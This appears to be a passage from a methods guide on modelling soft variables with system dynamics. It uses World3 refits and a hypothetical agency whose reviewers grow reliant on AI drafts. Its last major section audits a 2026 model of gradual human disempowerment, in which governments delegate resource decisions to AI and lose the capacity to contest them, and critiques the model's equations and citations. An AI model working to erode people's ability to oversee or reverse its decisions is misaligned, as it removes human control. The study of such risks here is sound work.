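Other researchers have compared World3's scenarios with later data. Graham Turner found in 2008 and again in 2012 that the standard run was the closest of the original scenarios. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used the later version of the model and newer data, and found that the closest matches were the scenario with doubled resources and one with rapid technical progress. The first ends in collapse and the second in a much milder decline. The scenarios are so similar up to about 2020 that a good match with the data doesn't show which one we are in. Heath and colleagues add that a simple exponential curve would also have matched population and industrial output so far.

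Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model by having a computer search for the values of 35 selected constants that best fit eight data series. This reduced the overall error by 18 percent. The new run still shows growth followed by collapse as resources run out, but most peaks are higher and come a few years later.

Some of the fitted constants are impossible or hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 percent, and the time that pollution takes to have an effect rose from 20 years to 116. The largest change that Nebel and colleagues report is 662 percent, for the lifetime of industrial capital, from 2 years to 15.24. But with a 2-year lifetime, half of all industrial capital would wear out each year, and a year's output is only about a third of the capital, so the original model could not have produced growth. The 1974 model used 14 years, so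 the fitted value is close to the original and the reported change is probably due to an error in the starting figure.

The search also found different sets of constants when it started from different values. They fitted about equally well, and all led to overshoot and collapse. This is reassuring about the shape of the curve, but it means the individual constants can't be treated as measurements. In the fit, the time social norms take to adjust fell from 20 years to 13, and the time people take to notice changes in life expectancy rose from 20 years to 34. These are two of the softest numbers in the model, and the search is weak evidence about either because it can produce impossible values, such as 102 percent of people working.

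Nebel and colleagues place the collapse between 2024 and 2030 but warn against relying on the timing. A blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, notes that their graph implied a significant slump in the world economy by 2025 at the latest, and that motor vehicle production has not followed the curve for industrial output. Vehicles are a narrow proxy, but the gap is another reason to treat the date with caution. In *Understanding Global Systems Today*, Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) fitted the model to data from 1995 to 2012 but did not assess overshoot, because there are no accurate data on the physical limits.

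*Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026) reports the most thorough fit of World3 so far. It adjusts 54 constants at once to match 22 historical series, 14 of them about population. Total population and life expectancy came within about 5 or 6 percent of the record. Industrial output per person grew too slowly after 2000, because the model has no way for productivity to rise. Measured reserves of resources grew, while the stock in the model can only shrink. The biggest misfits involve technology and discovery, which Nordhaus and the Sussex group said World3 underrated in the first reviews half a century ago.

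Costa-Alves and colleagues left the model's 53 table functions unchanged, since fitting every point would have required adjusting far more numbers than the data could support. They also found that the effect of pollution on death rates can't be estimated from historical data. Pollution has never reached the level where the curve starts to rise, so any steepness beyond that point fits the past equally well.

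*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) adds the growth of data centres to World3 to study their effect on pollution. *From Complexity to Clarity* (Pierrel et al., 2025) drops the numbers and rebuilds the story of *The Limits to Growth* from 13 variables and 40 qualitative rules. This avoids false precision but, like a causal loop diagram, leaves out how strong each loop is.

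### What the record can show about soft variables

Desired family size is the best case for putting a soft variable into a model. The team gave it a unit, found that the model was sensitive to it, and lowered its value when the trends showed that it was too high. After fitting, the model reproduces the fall in death rates and the later fall in birth rates. Leaving the variable out would have meant assuming that people want the same number of children however they live, which the record clearly contradicts.

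The record is much less informative about the parts of the equation. Births depend on the norm, the response to income, how many children parents expect to lose, and birth control. A norm of 4 children with an income response of 0.7 gives 2.8 children, and so does a norm of 3.5 with a response of 0.8. Birth statistics can't separate these two cases, but a survey could if it asked people with rising and falling incomes how many children they wanted.

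Researchers had nothing to compare Forrester's quality-of-life score with. The later version of World3 instead has a human welfare index, modelled on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Researchers can check that index against published figures, and the standard run follows them well. But World3 calculates the index from life expectancy and economic output, so a good match mostly tests those two variables again and is not evidence that the model captures how people feel about their lives.

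The finding that large input errors don't change the shape of World3's results probably doesn't transfer to other models of soft variables, though it is the one their builders would most like to borrow. Costa-Alves and colleagues conclude that overshoot and collapse follow from World3's feedback structure, which includes a stock of resources that can only shrink and has no substitutes. Heath and colleagues say that leaving out renewable resources makes a collapse nearly certain. Growth that depends on such a stock has to stop eventually, whatever anyone assumes about family norms. The soft variables affect the timing and height of the peak.

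The agency's model has no stock of that kind. Reviewers can regain skill and claimants can regain trust, and a dip in skill may fade or grow depending on how strongly load affects checking. A modeller who cites World3 to show that guesses hardly affect the behaviour mode would rely on a physical limit that the agency doesn't have.

The historical record also ends before the part of the simulation where soft variables might matter most. The world has not had a decline like the one in the standard run, so we have no data on how families, voters and governments would respond to it. Nebel and colleagues think that the relationships in the model hold only until the peak, because people would reorganise their societies during a collapse, and they see no use in drawing conclusions from the curves after it. The agency's records have the same gap on a smaller scale. If its load has stayed between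 1.6 and 2.1 since the AI arrived, a model could match every month of that history and still be badly wrong about what happens at a load of 3.

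## Testing the model and reporting its uncertainty

A model can fit the past and still fail under new conditions, so a modeller needs other checks too. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* credits Forrester and Peter Senge with 17 tests, published in 1980. Four checks cover most of what needs testing: units, extreme conditions, past behaviour and sensitivity to guessed values. The order matters because, as Barlas (1994) argues in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, a wrong theory can produce the right curve, so a match with the past means little until the modeller has good reason to trust the equations.

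### Units and extreme conditions

Both sides of an equation must have the same unit. Reviewers multiplied by cases per reviewer per month gives cases per month, so the agency's capacity equation passes. Software can check this automatically, and a checklist from MIT OpenCourseWare lists this check before any simulation.

Equations with soft variables can wrongly pass a unit-consistency check. McLucas's example, performance = qualifications × motivation, passes only because none of its variables has a unit. Barlas also forbids scaling constants that have no meaning in real life. Suppose the agency's modeller writes trust = 0.00001 × cases checked. The units balance only if the constant means "trust gained per case", and nobody at the agency could say how to observe that.

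In an extreme-conditions test, the modeller sets a variable to zero or to an absurdly high value and checks whether the result is possible. People often find such results easier to judge than results under normal conditions. For example, the agency must catch no errors if it has no reviewers, and load must be zero if there are no claimants.

The step length needs the same treatment. Suppose the reliance equation from the section on leverage has weekly growth n = 0.06 and weekly fading d = 0.02, and a modeller who wants quarterly results multiplies both by 13. Reliance then jumps from 0 to 0.78 in the first quarter, past the resting level of 0.75 that it should approach from below. Running the equation in weekly steps gives 0.50. If n were 0.1 a week, the same shortcut would give a reliance of 1.3, which is impossible because reliance is a share of reviewers' behaviour.

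### Past behaviour

Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, calls a good match with past data necessary but weak evidence, since a modeller can always fit any set of data as closely as they like. He recommends looking at the kind of error as well as its size, using a formula that splits the average squared error into three parts:

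mean squared error = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × (1 − r) × (product of the standard deviations)

Here r is the correlation between the simulated and the real series. Suppose four quarterly surveys put trust in the agency at 0.40, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.36 (all the agency's numbers are invented). One model gives 0.42, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.38, and another gives 0.38 every time. Both are off by 0.02 in every quarter, so their mean squared errors are identical. The first model's error is all in the means, because it always overestimates trust, while the second's is all in the standard deviations, because its estimate never changes. With 400 people per survey, a 4-point swing between quarters is probably noise, so the second model is better for studying the long run.

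Tuning the model on the first part of the record and comparing its output with the rest is a stronger test. Significance tests are less helpful. Barlas points out that the usual test is informative only when it rejects the model, and it will rarely do so with eight quarterly surveys.

### Three kinds of sensitivity

Once the model has passed these checks, the modeller varies the guesses and sees what changes. Ford, Amlin and Backus (1983), in *A Practical Approach to Sensitivity Testing of System Dynamics Models*, credit Mass and Senge with separating changes in the numerical results, the behaviour mode and the recommended policy.

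| What changes | Example from the agency | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | If the strength of the skill loop, s, is 0.6 instead of 0.2, a dip in skill takes longer to fade, but it still fades | Setting next year's budget |
| The behaviour mode | If s is 1.4, the dip grows | Explaining or warning of a collapse |
| The preferred policy | If trust falls ten times as fast as it builds, improving the good months is almost worthless. If it falls as fast as it builds, this works about as well as cutting the bad months | Choosing between the two |

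The best policy can change even when the behaviour mode doesn't. In the trust example, trust settles at a steady level whichever ratio is right, but how the agency should spend its money depends on the ratio. The reverse can also happen. For example, a cap on AI drafts may be the best option whether skill recovers or collapses.

In *Sensitivity Analysis in System Dynamics*, Tank-Nielsen argues that whether a model counts as sensitive to a parameter depends on the model's purpose. If a model exists to explain why a system overshoots, it isn't sensitive to a parameter that only makes the overshoot bigger, but it is sensitive to one that turns the overshoot into a smooth levelling-off. Tank-Nielsen leaves the final judgement to the client, who knows what the model is for. To automate the comparison of curve shapes, Hekimoğlu and Barlas measure features such as the level where a curve settles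 or the size of its swings in *Sensitivity Analysis of System Dynamics Models by Behavior Pattern Measures*.

Barlas also uses sensitivity analysis to check the equations, and recommends doing so before comparing the model's output with historical data. If a small rise in load makes the simulated office collapse, real offices should be that fragile too. If they aren't, the model is missing something.

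### Changing the shape of a curve

Modellers often skip table functions when they test sensitivity. Moizer, Arthur and Moffatt (2001), in *A Formal but Non-Automated Method to Test the Sensitivity of System Dynamics*, leave them out of their manual procedure as impractical because each curve consists of many numbers. The million runs of World3 included the curves but moved every point by the same percentage, so the shapes of the curves did not change.

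In 2010, John Hearne proposed a way to test whether a model's conclusion depends on the assumed shape of a curve. The modeller multiplies the curve by a second, triangular curve, which equals 1 at both ends and 1 + m at some point p in between. Varying m, the size of the distortion, and p, its location, produces many different shapes. A computer can then search for the smallest distortion that changes the model's conclusion. If a tiny one is enough, the conclusion depends on a guess about the curve's shape.

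Eker, Slinger and Yucel, in *Investigating an automated method for the sensitivity analysis of functions*, tried this on a simulated epidemic among 10,000 people. The curve converts the share of people infected into the rate at which others catch the disease. Without any distortion, about 1,200 people are infected at the peak. The search gave three quite different answers:

- To push the peak above 3,000, the curve has to rise by up to 69 percent at its low end.
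- To push it above 6,000, no distortion works unless the curve takes impossible values.
- To stop the epidemic, so that more than 9,900 people are still uninfected after a year, a drop of up to 41 percent at the low end is enough.

A modeller with a limited budget should find out how fast the disease spreads from the first few cases and spend less effort on the rest of the curve.

The search also bends parts of the curve that the simulation never reaches, so the modeller has to check which parts are in use. Bending the curve with a single triangle can't raise its left side and lower its right. Eker and colleagues added a second corner and let the ends move, which changed little in this model but allows more shapes. Their fuller account is *Sensitivity analysis of graphical functions* (Eker, Slinger and colleagues, 2014).

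Movable ends suit the agency's overload curve, where the experts' disagreement grows with load. The modeller can start from the benchmark (1 ÷ load) and multiply it by

1 + m × (load − 1) ÷ 2

for loads between 1 and 3. A single number then comes close to reproducing each expert's curve.

| Load | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's curve | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Benchmark with m = −0.55 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
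| Team leader's curve | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Benchmark with m = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Running the model with values of m from −0.55 to 0.5 therefore covers roughly the whole range of the experts' opinions. Changes in slope need particular care because they can change how a feedback loop behaves. Tank-Nielsen shows that replacing a rising curve with a falling one turns a balancing loop that passes through it into a reinforcing one, and replacing it with a flat curve stops the loop from working.

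### Changing several numbers at once

Testing one parameter at a time can miss a collapse. Suppose a 1 percent rise in load raises reviewers' reliance on the AI's drafts by *a* percent, and a 1 percent rise in reliance cuts the number of cases they can check properly by *b* percent. The strength of the loop is *s* = *a* × *b*, and a dip in skill grows if *s* is above 1. The best guess for both *a* and *b* is 0.8, but either could be as high as 1.1. Raising only one of them to 1.1 gives *s* = 0.88, while raising both gives *s* = 1.21.

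| a | b | s | A dip in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | fades |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | fades |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.88 | fades |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | grows |

Someone who changes a, resets it and then changes b will report that the dip always fades, because they never change both together. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, follow Sam Savage in comparing this mistake to testing a scaffold made of several stairs by shaking one stair at a time.

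The share of parameter combinations that one-at-a-time tests can reach shrinks quickly as parameters are added. If the possible values of two parameters form a square with the best guess at the centre, the tests stay inside the circle that just fits the square, which covers 79 percent of it. With three parameters, the equivalent ball covers 52 percent of the cube. With ten, it covers about 0.25 percent of the equivalent box.

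Varying all the parameters at once need not take many runs. Ford and colleagues varied 45 parameters in a model of fuel use by American power companies, using 20 runs. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which meant dividing each parameter's range into 20 equally likely slices, drawing one value from each slice, and shuffling the values among the runs. The interval meant to cover 90 percent of outcomes for electricity generated from oil and gas in 1990 ran from about 150 to 950 billion kilowatt-hours. Ford and Michael McKay had already found in 1982 that 100 runs gave much the same general results as 20.

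### When nobody can defend a probability

The 90 percent in that result holds only if the ranges are right, the likelihoods within them are right, and the most important parameters vary independently. When those parameters don't vary independently, Ford and colleagues revise the model and repeat the analysis. For most soft variables, though, nobody can say how likely a value of 0.3 is compared with 0.6.

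In 1993, Steve Bankes of the RAND Corporation described an alternative that he called exploratory modelling. The modeller runs the model under many combinations of plausible assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them, to find out which assumptions a conclusion holds under. Richardson uses "exploratory" differently, for any model that nobody has fitted to hard data.

The share of runs in which a conclusion holds depends on the ranges the modeller chose for the parameters. Suppose the conclusion holds whenever n is larger than d, and each can be anything from 0 to 0.1. It then holds in half of all combinations. If the modeller extends the range for n to 0.2, the share rises to 75 percent, although nobody has learned anything about reviewers. The boundary, n = d, is more useful to report because it doesn't depend on the ranges.

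The economist Edward Leamer, whom Saltelli and colleagues quote, calls a conclusion sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be believable and the resulting range of conclusions is narrow enough to be useful.

### A threshold and a date

Some claims from a model require the agency to know less than others do. In the reliance equation, reliance settles at n ÷ (n + d), which is above one half exactly when n is greater than d. To conclude that reviewers will end up following the AI in more than half of what they do, the agency only has to know that reliance grows faster than it fades. It doesn't need to know either rate or the starting level.

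A claim about when reliance will pass one half needs all three. With R for the resting level and e₀ for the starting level,

weeks to reach one half = ln[(R − 0.5) ÷ (R − e₀)] ÷ ln(1 − n − d)

Suppose the agency introduces the AI on 4 January 2027.

| n per week | d per week | Reliance at the start | Resting level | First week above one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.75 | Week 14, April 2027 |
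| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.75 | Week 8, March 2027 |
| 0.006 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.75 | Week 137, August 2029 |
| 0.021 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.51 | Week 90, September 2028 |

Every row supports the threshold claim, but the dates differ by up to two and a half years. Reporting only "April 2027" would present the model's least certain result as its main one.

The agency can also test the threshold directly. At a reliance of exactly one half, the weekly change is 0.5 × (n − d), so its sign shows which rate is larger. The agency could use planted errors to find reviewers who follow the AI about half the time, then see whether their reliance goes up or down. With the fast rates, reliance would rise by about 12 points in eight weeks, enough to detect with a modest sample. With the slow rates, it would rise by less than 2 points, and the agency would have to wait much longer to detect the change.

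The threshold claim still depends on the structure of the equation. Suppose a fifth of the reviewers leave each year and their replacements arrive with no reliance. This removes about 0.004 of average reliance a week, in addition to d. With the slow rates, the growth rate and the total loss rate are now both 0.006, so reliance settles at about one half instead of 0.75. Varying n and d would not have revealed this, because the equation had no flow for people leaving. Rates that change with experience would cause a similar problem, for instance if reviewers became more sceptical as the novelty wore off.

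### How to write the numbers down

Suppose the agency expects 150,000 drafts a month next year with the same 200 reviewers, which means a load of 3. A poor report might say that the reviewers will catch 3,716 errors a month and support the figure with this table:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 9.778% |
| Overload effect | 0.3167 |
| Reliance growth | 0.06 |
| Reliance fading | 0.02 |

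A reader can't tell whether the error rate refers to drafts or final decisions, or what the overload effect multiplies. The 0.3167 is the average of three experts' estimates of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50, and reporting it to four decimal places hides how much they disagreed. The two reliance rates are guesses, but they look as well supported as the audited figure.

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed a notation for this problem, called NUSAP, in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). It describes a quantity by its numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is the error or range, and assessment is a summary judgement of reliability, which can be as short as "optimistic". Pedigree grades the process that produced the number, usually on several five-point scales. One scale covers the empirical basis, from crude speculation to direct measurement of a large sample.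 Others cover how close a proxy is to the real quantity, how rigorous the method was, and whether anyone compared the result with an independent measurement. Pedigree applies to a single number, whereas Homer's levels of evidence grade a whole model.

The better table below uses only the scale for empirical basis, from 0 to 4.

| Quantity and unit | Best guess | Range | Where it comes from | Grade | Assessment |
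|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts ÷ all drafts | 0.10 | 0.08–0.12 | Audit of 900 random drafts, 95 percent interval | 4 | Reliable for today's types of claim |
| Errors caught ÷ errors visible in the file, at a load of 3 | 0.25 | 0.12–0.40 | Curves from three staff; no records at this load | 1 | Could be too high or too low |
| n, share of independent behaviour that becomes reliant per week | none | 0.005–0.1 | Modeller's guess | 0 | Don't use for dates |
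| d, share of reliant behaviour that becomes independent per week | none | 0.002–0.1 | Modeller's guess | 0 | Don't use for dates |

With these ranges, reviewers would catch between about 1,400 and 7,200 of roughly 15,000 errors a month. Modelers can report this as "about 4,000, but possibly under 2,000 or over 7,000". They can say much more firmly that reviewers would miss most of the errors, because even the most optimistic expert expects them to catch only 40 percent. Managers probably need that conclusion more than the estimate of 4,000.

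A few rules follow for any report of this kind.

- Give no more digits than the range supports. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, criticise a food study that projected a reduction of 438 million hectares in farmland by 2050. Estimates of the land in use today are uncertain by around 1,000 million.
- Say what kind of range it is. A 95 percent interval from an audit and the spread of three opinions are different things, even if they look alike in a table.
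- Include the uncertainty from choices as well as from sampling. Lo Piano and colleagues object that the organisers of PISA, the international school tests, report only the standard error of each country's score. Leaving out some pupils with special needs or recent immigrants can also move a country's rank. They suggest wording such as "between five and twenty".
- Put conclusions that hold across the whole range first, and single best guesses after them.

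Saltelli and colleagues give priority to assumptions with a weak pedigree and a strong influence on the result. In the agency's table, the share of errors caught at a load of 3 fits both criteria. A better audit of the drafts would hardly narrow the range of results.

### Auditing the model

A table of results can look complete and still rest on an assumption that was never made a parameter. In 2000, the Dutch government asked its public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause if the statistical link between them were causal. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year. Researchers later listed 35 assumptions behind that estimate. Saltelli and colleagues report that the assumptions with the greatest expected influence also had the weakest pedigree, and that the most important was that the link was causal at all. Some of the worst problems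 were in figures the institute had taken from other fields.

Saltelli and colleagues call this kind of scrutiny sensitivity auditing. It extends sensitivity analysis from the numbers to the choices behind them, and it brings in people affected by the model as well as experts. Its seven rules, in the current version by Lo Piano and colleagues, translate into questions for the agency:

1. Does the mathematics inform the decision, or only make it look scientific?
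2. What does the model take for granted, such as that reviewers may correct what they find?
3. Has anyone understated or exaggerated the uncertainty of an input?
4. Which assumptions could overturn the advice, and did the modeller find them before a critic did?
5. Can an outsider get the equations and rerun them?
6. Is this the right question, or would claimants rather know how long a wrong refusal lasts?
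7. Did the tests vary everything together?

Lo Piano and colleagues illustrate the rules largely with their own earlier audits of other people's work. These cases are good evidence that the rules uncover faults, but they don't show whether audited models lead to better decisions. Two auditors could also easily answer the sixth question differently.

### Can wide ranges dismiss any model?

Reporting honest ranges makes it easier for opponents to argue that the model is too uncertain to be useful. Saltelli and colleagues cite historical accounts of tobacco companies exaggerating doubts about the harm from smoking, and of industry doing the same to delay limits on beryllium, a toxic metal. The agency's AI supplier might likewise insist that n and d could each be anything from 0 to 0.1, so that reliance could settle at any level and there is no case for a cap on drafts.

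A wide range for an input doesn't always mean a wide range for the conclusion. The share of errors that reviewers catch at a load of 3 is uncertain by a factor of three, but they miss most errors across that whole range. Where the conclusion does change, as with reliance, the ranges show which measurement would settle it. The supplier's position also needs support, because "no cap" is safe only if reliance fades at least as fast as it grows, or if high reliance does no harm.

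Both sides should also have to justify the endpoints of their ranges, preferably before anyone runs the model. Tank-Nielsen would treat a value as suspect if it stops the model from matching history, unless another reasonable change restores the match. Ford and colleagues don't fully agree, since their ranges describe future years, when a parameter may differ from its past value. A sensible compromise is to allow such a value if its proponent can explain what will have changed.

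Narrow ranges need the same scrutiny. The safety model for the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain treated the rock as uniform, although it had cracks, and put the speed of water through it at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers later found traces of chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which pointed to a speed of about 3 metres a year, roughly 3,000 times the top of the range.

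A model can't justify its advice if that advice changes within a range of values that both sides accept, and the measurement that would narrow the range is impractical. The model then deserves dismissal for that decision, and the managers have to choose on other grounds, such as which mistake would be easier to undo. For example, a cap on drafts can be lifted in a week, but lost skill may take years to rebuild.

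## Checking a published model of AI disempowerment

Sahoo's 2026 workshop paper simulates governments that let AI systems allocate public resources. In the simulations, people lose the ability to take back these decisions within 15 to 20 years. The paper is worth checking closely because Sahoo published the equations, the parameter values and their sources, and a sensitivity analysis. Most arguments about gradual disempowerment give a reader much less to check.

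### The model and its results

Sahoo argues that AI systems which filter information amplify whatever attracts attention, so governments chase visible crises and neglect slow risks. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, and officials delegate more decisions to AI. Experts leave or lose practice, the remaining staff find it harder to contest the AI's recommendations, and officials delegate still more. Two equations represent this loop:

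capacity next year = capacity × (1 − δ × delegation − α if capacity goes unused)

delegation = f(salience, 1 ÷ capacity)

Capacity is the ability of institutions to contest and change what the AI recommends. Delegation is the share of allocation decisions that nobody deliberates on, from 0 to 1. Salience is how strongly AI systems amplify attention-grabbing issues. The function f increases with salience and decreases with capacity. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly erosion from delegation, at 0.08, and α, the yearly atrophy from disuse, at 0.09. Sahoo says recovery becomes infeasible below a certain level of capacity, because rebuilding expertise would have to compete for money with AI systems that already do the work.

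| Run | δ | α | Years until recovery is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 |
| Fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 |
| Baseline with standard safeguards | 0.08 | 0.09 | 25–35 |
| Baseline with protected budgets for long-term work | 0.08 | 0.09 | 38 ± 5 |

The standard safeguards include public registers where people can contest AI decisions. With these safeguards, the main text gives 25 to 35 years, but a figure caption gives 25 ± 4. According to the appendix, safeguards add 5 to 10 years, which would make the range 20 to 30. The equations contain no variable for any safeguard, so a reader can't work out which range is right.

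### What the equations leave out

Each year's capacity is the previous year's multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so capacity can never rise, however many people an institution hires. Sahoo describes institutions above the threshold as still able to rebuild, but under the equation no institution can. The equation also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for a full package of reforms, so that run must rely on something outside the published equations.

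The missing inflow also explains why the result looks robust. Sahoo varied both rates and concluded that the timeline changes but the endpoint doesn't. Any positive rates lead to the same endpoint in this equation, so the test could not have come out differently. Sahoo says that a society with high initial capacity can keep delegation in check, but in the equation this is possible only if delegation falls to exactly zero and capacity never goes unused. With delegation held at 0.1, capacity still halves in about 86 years.

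Sahoo's text also doesn't give a number for the threshold or specify f, and both omissions affect the dates. If delegation is complete from the start and capacity always goes unused, capacity shrinks by 17 percent a year and reaches 6 percent of its initial level after 15 years and 2 percent after 20. If only the delegation term applies, 29 percent is left after 15 years and 19 percent after 20. The published date therefore fits a threshold of 2 percent or 29 percent. If recovery became infeasible once half the capacity had gone, the same rates would put the date at 4 to 8 years.

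The scenarios are also not quite consistent with each other. If the threshold is set so that the baseline takes 15 to 20 years with both terms at full strength, the slow scenario takes 55 to 73 years instead of 40 to 50. With the delegation term alone, it takes 41 to 55 years, which is much closer. The disuse term may have rarely applied, or delegation may have grown during the runs, but we can't tell without f.

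### Where the 8 and 9 percent come from

Sahoo's appendix supports δ with studies of organisations, privatisation and AI oversight. The AI oversight studies include a "Bansal et al. (2021)", which supposedly found that people's ability to correct an AI fell by 10 to 15 percent a month. A loss of 10 percent a month compounds to 1 − 0.9¹² = 72 percent a year, and 15 percent a month to 86 percent. Sahoo mistakes the monthly rate for an annual one, concluding that the loss is about 10 to 15 percent a year, and then calls 8 percent conservative.

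The reference combines two papers, and neither measured a monthly loss. Its title comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), for which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues hired 25 online workers to play each version of a game. Players saw objects on an assembly line and either accepted an AI's verdict on whether each one was defective or pressed a button to get the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. The game gave players no skill at spotting defects, so it couldn't show a loss of that skill. They had to learn when the AI made mistakes, and on average got better at this as they played.

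The reference's year and several of its names match *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at a 2021 conference. In the study, 1,626 people judged reviews or answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. This is relevant to oversight, but the study compares groups of people and doesn't follow anyone's skill over time.

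The atrophy rate, α, has a similar problem. Sahoo says complex cognitive skills decline by 10 to 20 percent a month, citing Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown (2009). That paper, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, is about short-term memory for words, and it argues against the idea that such memories fade with time alone. A loss of 10 to 20 percent a month compounds to 72 to 93 percent a year, but Sahoo's appendix converts it to 60 to 95 percent in one place and 8 to 12 percent in another.

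Other citations look doubtful too:

- For a loss of 5 to 15 percent of operational knowledge in manufacturing, Sahoo cites Argote and Miron-Spektor's *Organizational Learning* (2011), whose abstract presents a theoretical framework.
- For the capability that the UK Prison Service lost through privatisation, Sahoo cites a 1989 book. Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.
- For losses when organisations change leaders, Sahoo cites a paper whose title is about superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity.

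The 8 and 9 percent figures are guesses, and citing sources for them makes them look better supported than they are, though none of this shows that 8 percent is wrong. If the monthly figures were right and delegation were complete, less than a tenth of capacity would remain after two years.

### The budget test

Sahoo also compares the model with US federal spending. By Sahoo's classification, spending on prevention and long-term work fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and didn't recover after the financial crisis. Sahoo takes this as a sign that institutions that shift resources to emergencies lose the ability to shift them back.

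That is a fall of 39 percent in 17 years, or about 2.8 percent a year. If spending tracks capacity, the paper's only time series implies a rate much closer to the slow scenario, which puts the date 40 to 50 years away, than to the baseline. But spending is a weak proxy for capacity, and hardly any government delegated budget decisions to AI in those years, so the series can't test the delegation term.

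The percentages also need correcting. Sahoo reports that prevention fell from 86 to 52 percent of total federal spending, which would put the total at about $175 billion in both years. The federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages are probably shares of the two categories that Sahoo selected, so they depend on which programmes count as prevention.

### Measured rates of forgetting

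Economists have measured forgetting in organisations, most famously in the shipyards that built American cargo ships during the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut, quotes a 1990 estimate that the yards lost 15 to 25 percent of their knowledge a month, and a later estimate by Peter Thompson of 3 to 6 percent. Thompson's own summary of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), which used records from the National Archives, is more cautious. He reports that the rates are far below the earlier ones and "may well be zero". The two analyses of the same shipyards therefore range from nearly total loss within a year to possibly none.

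The cause of the forgetting matters as much as its rate. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records linking individual paramedics to each emergency in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They found that staff turnover contributed twice as much to ambulance companies' forgetting as the decay of individual skill. An agency that lost capacity this way would do better to keep its experienced reviewers than to run refresher courses. Sahoo's equation can't distinguish turnover from skill decay.

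The rate of forgetting also depends on the kind of task. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, people learned two tasks and came back up to 114 days later. The results suggest that people may forget almost nothing of continuous tasks like riding a bicycle but a good deal of procedures like operating a computer. Checking a benefits claim against the rules is more like a procedure.

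Direct evidence on AI is newer, and the best-known field study comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool and some in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The drop could plausibly be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for doubt. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two other measures of detection didn't fall significantly.

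Randomised experiments give firmer evidence over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) covers 1,222 people who did arithmetic or reading tasks. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school mathematics students who practised with unrestricted AI later did worse without it than students who had practised alone. A tutor version that held back direct answers largely avoided the harm. These students were still learning the material, so part of the gap may be because they learned less, not because they lost skill. In an agency, reduced learning would affect new recruits, while loss of skill would affect experienced staff.

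People who choose to use AI may also differ from those who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help on logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, 11 percent fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who hadn't, but weaker solvers may have asked for help more often. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that participants got worse at spotting fake content on their own after relying on AI checks, and that 27 percent of them thought they had improved when their scores had fallen.

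*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews many of these studies and concludes that they don't establish durable skill loss. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no later decline. The evidence favours the direction of Sahoo's loop, at least for individuals in the short run. It doesn't give a yearly rate for a ministry, and scaling a 15-minute effect up to a year would not produce a valid one.

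### Two other simulations

Park, Kim and Han, in *The enrichment paradox*, allow for recovery:

change in capability = α × (capability + 0.01) × (1 − capability) × (1 − delegation) − β × capability × delegation

The first term is learning, which needs practice and some existing capability. The second is forgetting, at rate β (the paper's α is a learning rate, unlike Sahoo's). Delegation grows whenever the AI's capability exceeds people's. In the simulations, human capability collapses once AI reaches about 0.85 of expert level. Requiring a fifth of tasks to be done without AI raises the remaining human capability from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper presents this as a 92 percent increase, which is correct, but people still lose more than two thirds of their capability.

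They fitted β to four studies, one value to each.

| Study | Decline they assumed | β | Loss in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using a chatbot | 17% after 4 sessions | 0.047 a session | depends on the number of sessions |
| Colonoscopy doctors | 21% after 12 weeks | 0.02 a week | about 65% |
| Drivers using satellite navigation | 30% over 36 months | 0.01 a month | about 11% |
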